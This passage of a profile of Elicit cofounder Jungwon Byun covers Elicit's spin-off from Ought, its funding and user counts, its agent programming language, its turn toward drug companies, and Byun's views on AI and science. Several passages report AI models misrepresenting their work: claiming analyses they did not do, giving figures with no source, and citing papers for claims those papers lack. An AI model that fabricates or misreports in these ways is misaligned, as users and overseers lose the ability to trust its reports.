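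Funding this work was harder. Byun said in the August session that Ought was experimenting with donations from Elicit's users and might launch more commercial products, such as a paid service that let organisations run Elicit on their own documents. She agreed that people's willingness to pay was one of the best signs of a product's value, but she also wanted to keep Elicit accessible. Stuhlmüller said that the needs of users and alignment research sometimes conflicted, and that Ought would probably find it harder to choose well between them as a for-profit company. Thirteen months later, he and Byun spun Elicit off as a for-profit company.

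## Elicit as a company and Byun's position in 2026

Elicit became independent in September 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, most of Ought's staff moved there, and Ought acquired a stake in the business.

### The spin-off

Stuhlmüller and Byun ran the charity that was selling and would run the company that was buying. If the price was too low, Elicit's shareholders, presumably including the two of them, would gain at the expense of a charity whose donors had paid for the work.

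Ought left the decision to three directors with no conflict of interest in the new company: Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on existential risk. Stuhlmüller, who had long sat on the board, was not one of them. Nonprofit lawyers advised the three directors, who also had an independent valuation of the intellectual property.

This was a sensible safeguard against a cheap sale to insiders. But the directors were already supporters of Ought, since Christiano had helped to fund it and Evans had publicised its experiments. Their statement omits the price and the size of Ought's stake, so outsiders cannot tell how good a deal the charity got.

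The directors gave two reasons for the sale. Elicit could raise money and grow faster as a company, and the stake made the sale financially prudent for Ought even apart from its mission. They thought it might be important for AI to always be as good at helping people answer hard questions as the technology allowed. A small charity that relied on donations would have struggled to keep up with the technology.

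They expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, and it has been nearly inactive since. It may resume work if Elicit, its former product, returns profits to investors.

Byun told Latent Space in 2024 that the change from nonprofit to company was "really not that eventful", because the team had already been releasing something every week. She said Elicit would be "opinionated about how we make money", but she saw little conflict between money and mission. A research tool that didn't help people discover the truth, she argued, would not sell. Stuhlmüller had been less confident in 2022, when he expected such choices to be harder in a for-profit company.

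Her argument works only if customers can tell a true answer from a convincing one, and in 2026 she told KQED that this was getting harder. Early models invented papers, which anyone could discover with a quick search. Newer ones may link to a real paper for a claim it does not contain, and the reader has to read the whole paper to find out. A company could make money for quite a while despite such errors. Elicit links its claims to specific sentences in its sources, which makes checking easier, but customers still have to do it.

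### Users, revenue and investment

Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding along with its independence. The venture firm Fifty Years led the round, and individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis. More than 200,000 researchers were using Elicit each month, 20 times the figure Byun had given 13 months earlier. The release of ChatGPT during those months probably helped, because it drew attention to similar tools.

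Elicit reached $1 million in annualized revenue four months after launch, according to Latent Space. One of the hosts overstated this as "a million in revenue". Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so Elicit was probably taking in about $83,000 a month. "Launch" presumably refers to the new company's paid product, because people had been using Elicit since 2021.

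In February 2025, Elicit announced that it had raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation, in a round led by Spark Capital and Footwork. It had more than 400,000 monthly users but gave no new revenue figure. The number of monthly users had doubled in 17 months, after growing twentyfold in the previous 13. Percentage growth had slowed sharply, but Elicit had added about 200,000 monthly users in each period.

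In October 2026, Elicit claimed on its homepage that over 5 million researchers trusted it, without giving a time period. This is probably the number of people who have ever used the product, including those who tried it once and left, rather than the number who use it each month. In August 2022, more than four times as many people had tried Elicit as used it each month. Monthly use could therefore have grown well past 400,000, or it could have hardly changed while many people came and went.

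80,000 Hours says Byun "has helped millions of researchers", a claim presumably based on a total of this kind. It may be fair if trying Elicit counts as help, but it does not mean millions of people use it regularly. The credit also belongs to the whole company.

### Rebuilding the product

Elicit planned to use its 2025 funding to expand beyond academic research. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that in March or April of that year the company began rebuilding its product around AI agents, systems that choose their own steps. Until then, Elicit had mostly led users through a fixed sequence of finding papers, screening them, extracting data and writing up the results.

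Agents can handle a much wider range of requests, but they are less predictable. Byun said that people who use AI for high-stakes decisions need it to behave consistently, which goes against the fuzzy nature of language models. But a system that is too rigid conflicts with the "bitter lesson", AI researcher Rich Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built around human knowledge.

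Elicit dealt with this by designing its own programming language. If a user wants to know which of 10,000 papers report heart damage from a drug, a model writes a short program that might screen every paper, then extract the dose and side effects from the relevant ones. A separate component runs the program and sends each paper to a model with the same instructions. The model that wrote the program cannot skip papers or stop early, because it does not control how the program runs.

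According to the website AI Learning, the language is called AshPL, and Elicit's James Brady presented it at a conference held by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Making agentic workflows trustworthy and verifiable with a custom DSL* (2026), which appears to summarize the same talk, describes the language as Turing-incomplete, meaning it cannot express every possible computation. Designers of such languages often leave out unlimited loops so that a program is certain to finish and is easier to check in advance.

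Byun said the system would treat document 9,999 exactly as it treated document 5, and that "there's just no other model that can make that guarantee". Stuhlmüller was more cautious in the same interview, saying he thought Anthropic had recently launched a workflows feature with similar properties.

The guarantee also covers only the steps, so a model can still misread a document. In May 2026, Elicit reported a score of 96 percent for data extraction in a test on 994 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. If that means 4 percent of the extracted facts were wrong, extracting one fact from each of 10,000 papers would produce about 400 mistakes. These should be easier to trace, though, because the user can see which step each paper went through.

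The language is supposed to prevent failures like those Stuhlmüller described after asking Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. Some of the systems admitted that they had not analysed the papers. He called the experiment anecdotal and did not say how many times he ran it or which systems failed. Byun told KQED a similar story about asking Claude where it had got some detailed figures and being told that they had not come from anywhere. Neither story shows how often such failures happen.

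### Whether better models will make this unnecessary

Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, pointed out that developers often build structure around a model to make up for its weaknesses, and then the next model makes that structure unnecessary. Stuhlmüller replied that this was hard to predict and depended on the question. A user who asks for a program that passes certain tests can check it by running them. But when the question is whether any paper refutes a claim, the user can't check a "no" by looking at it and needs to know that the search would have found such a paper if there was one. He expected questions like this to stay harder for models for a while, but added, "we'll see."

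He is right that a negative answer is only as reliable as the search behind it. But a stronger model might search reliably and accurately record what it did, and then customers would have less need for Elicit's language. Stuhlmüller leaves open whether checking the steps is the best answer. Elicit's May 2026 post *Planning is unsolved* is similarly modest. It argues that people should not count on size alone to make models good at helping them plan.

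Elicit has two other reasons for keeping the structure, both of which would apply even if models were careful. Byun told KQED that auditors or regulators may ask a drug company how it reached a conclusion months or years afterwards, so the company must be able to reproduce the work. Stuhlmüller said that Elicit increasingly uses one capable model to direct the work and smaller ones for simpler tasks, which avoids paying for the largest model at every step.

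Elicit released its agent platform in beta in December 2025 and the full Research Agent in August 2026. At the August launch, Elicit reported results from BioDecisionBench, a test of advice on drug-development decisions. Its agent covered 76.7 percent of the key considerations, compared with 68.8 percent for Claude Opus 5 Max. This is some evidence that Elicit's design still adds something to what a strong model can do alone. However, Elicit wrote the test, and covering more of the key considerations does not necessarily lead to a better recommendation.

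### The move towards drug companies

Byun says academics are still Elicit's largest group of users, but the company has put much of its recent effort into selling to drug companies. Labenz said Elicit worked with seven of the top 20 life sciences companies. Elicit's April 2026 post *How AI will change Pharma R&D* mentions more than 500 conversations with top drug companies and outside advisers.

Byun said most of this work comes at the two ends of drug development. At the start, biologists look for ways to treat a disease and may want to rank thousands of genes as possible targets. After the main clinical trials, commercial and medical teams decide which patients a drug is for and have to convince regulators and insurers that it is better than the alternatives.

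Her most detailed example, which she gave KQED, is a research director at one of the largest drug companies who manages 40 scientists and has to decide what they work on. The director used Elicit to map about 16,000 cancer drugs. The map was meant to show where many companies were already competing, which approaches had good evidence, and where there might be an opening. Well-understood biology is a safer bet than a newer idea but attracts more competitors.

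This is a good use for a system that repeats the same steps thousands of times, because the director can compare the drugs fairly only if Elicit has assessed them all in the same way. Byun did not say what the director decided, and it would take years to find out whether the decision was right. The customer stories Elicit published with Research Agent have a similar limitation. In one, a clinical director at a large drug company said that literature research which used to take weeks now took days, but better decisions are harder to demonstrate than faster research.

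Drug companies also make commercial sense as customers. Byun said Elicit usually replaces work they pay outside firms to do, and they spend far more on those services than on computing. But Elicit has to replace the service completely, and buyers are used to paying much less for software. She also argued that drug companies should build only the tools that give them an advantage over competitors, and should buy software for systematic reviews, which have to follow much the same rules at every company.

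These customers need help judging evidence as well as finding it. Byun considers citation counts and journal prestige poor guides to quality, and noted that one of the foundational papers on the gene-editing method CRISPR did not appear in a top journal. She wants Elicit to assess how a study was done and let researchers set their own standards. A trial with only a few patients may be the best available for a rare disease but nearly worthless for a common one. She acknowledged that the agent was still imprecise at judging which sources were better.

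The work is fairly different from what Ought originally had in mind, which included questions such as climate policy. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that decisions by governments and large AI projects are likely to matter most. Drug development is a sensible place to test Elicit's methods, since the decisions are expensive and there is a lot of published evidence, but success there would not show that governments will use them. Brady is now Elicit's head of government partnerships, so the company is at least trying to reach governments.

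### Byun's job

As of 23 November 2026, Elicit's team page still lists Byun as "Cofounder & COO", with Stuhlmüller as cofounder and chief executive. No later announcement changes either title. The 26 people on the page, up from the 12 Byun mentioned in 2024, include a sales and marketing team with experience in the life sciences.

Elicit has a head of operations, Sarah Park, so Byun probably spends less time on administration than she did at Ought. In her 2026 interviews she talked mostly about customers, product design and hiring.

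She described a recent decision about whether to hire an executive. After many interviews and references, she worried that she would give too much weight to whatever she had heard last. She had already written down what the role required, so she gave Claude the interview notes, emails and feedback and asked it for evidence on about 20 points, such as whether the candidate had consistently met targets. She went through these piece by piece because she did not trust Claude to do everything at once. She turned to ratings and an overall judgement only after that. This is close to factored cognition, with a model doing the work that Ought once gave to human participants.

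### Her views on work and science

Byun expects AI to produce the first draft of almost everything. She told The Cognitive Revolution that within a few years "generation will more or less be a solved problem", and that people's work will be to judge whether the AI did the right thing, did it well and can be trusted. She thinks there is a lot of this work, because people often cannot explain what good work looks like or how often AI gets it wrong. Someone has to write down the standards, collect examples and build tools for checking. So she sees a chance for people to move into new kinds of work, as well as a threat to their jobs.

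Checking will plausibly become more important, but it is less clear that it will employ many people. AI can help with checking too, as it did when Byun was assessing the executive, and Elicit wrote in 2024 about using language models to evaluate its own product. People may also struggle to judge drafts in a field where they have never had to write one.

She told KQED that one of her more controversial beliefs is that creativity is "actually just really powerful search". People make several leaps of inference at once, often without knowing how. She thinks an AI system that mapped all the relationships between existing findings might make the same leaps by following those relationships. With this idea in mind, she uses Elicit to explore ALS, a fatal nerve disease, asking which treatments exist, what remains unknown and whether something in one area could help in another.

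This account is reasonable for discoveries that combine known facts, but less convincing for those that require a new concept, which would not be on the map. Search also requires a way to recognise a good result among an enormous number of useless ones, and Byun says people struggle to explain what good looks like. Stuhlmüller was more doubtful in 2024, when he told Latent Space that models were good at conclusions close to ones people had already reached but worse at surprising connections.

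Byun believes AI will speed up science, but within limits. To measure how long cancer patients survive, she said, "you just have to wait 10 years". Some trials can get results sooner by using earlier signs, such as whether a tumour has grown, but more computing can't shorten the wait for survival data. She expects AI to save time on the work before and after trials. She also told The Cognitive Revolution that companies might use simulations to design trials better, and that regulators could be more flexible about rare diseases, where joining a trial is almost a form of treatment.

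When KQED's hosts asked about AI agents that run science largely by themselves, Byun said it was "just a matter of time", though it could take quite a while because making and validating a drug is so complicated. Her reason was that people will never stop trying to cure diseases, which doesn't show that they will succeed.

### What worries her

Byun told KQED that she worries a lot about large-scale social change and job loss. She said "we don't have a good answer" to what happens if things become very consolidated and automated. It bothers her that people hear they should be anxious about AI but not what they can do about it, and she admitted she couldn't tell them either.

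She is hopeful partly because there are still so many problems to solve, such as rare diseases with few treatments. She also wondered whether the difference between a utopia and a dystopia is sometimes a matter of tone, since someone could describe the present as a dystopia even though plenty of people are happy in it. That idea is somewhat reassuring about a future that only looks strange, but it does not address her worry about concentrated power, because people can be fairly happy and still have no say in how a few companies or governments treat them.

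Stuhlmüller's main concern, which he described to The Cognitive Revolution, was instead that AI could make people's reasoning worse, because developers train models to look good and be persuasive. He said developers could also train models to seek the truth, and he thought either outcome was still possible.

Byun hopes that if AI handles more of today's problems, people will have time for harder ones, including what their institutions should look like and how to use such powerful technology. These questions are close to the one that drew her to Ought. She did not say how people without much power would take part in answering them.
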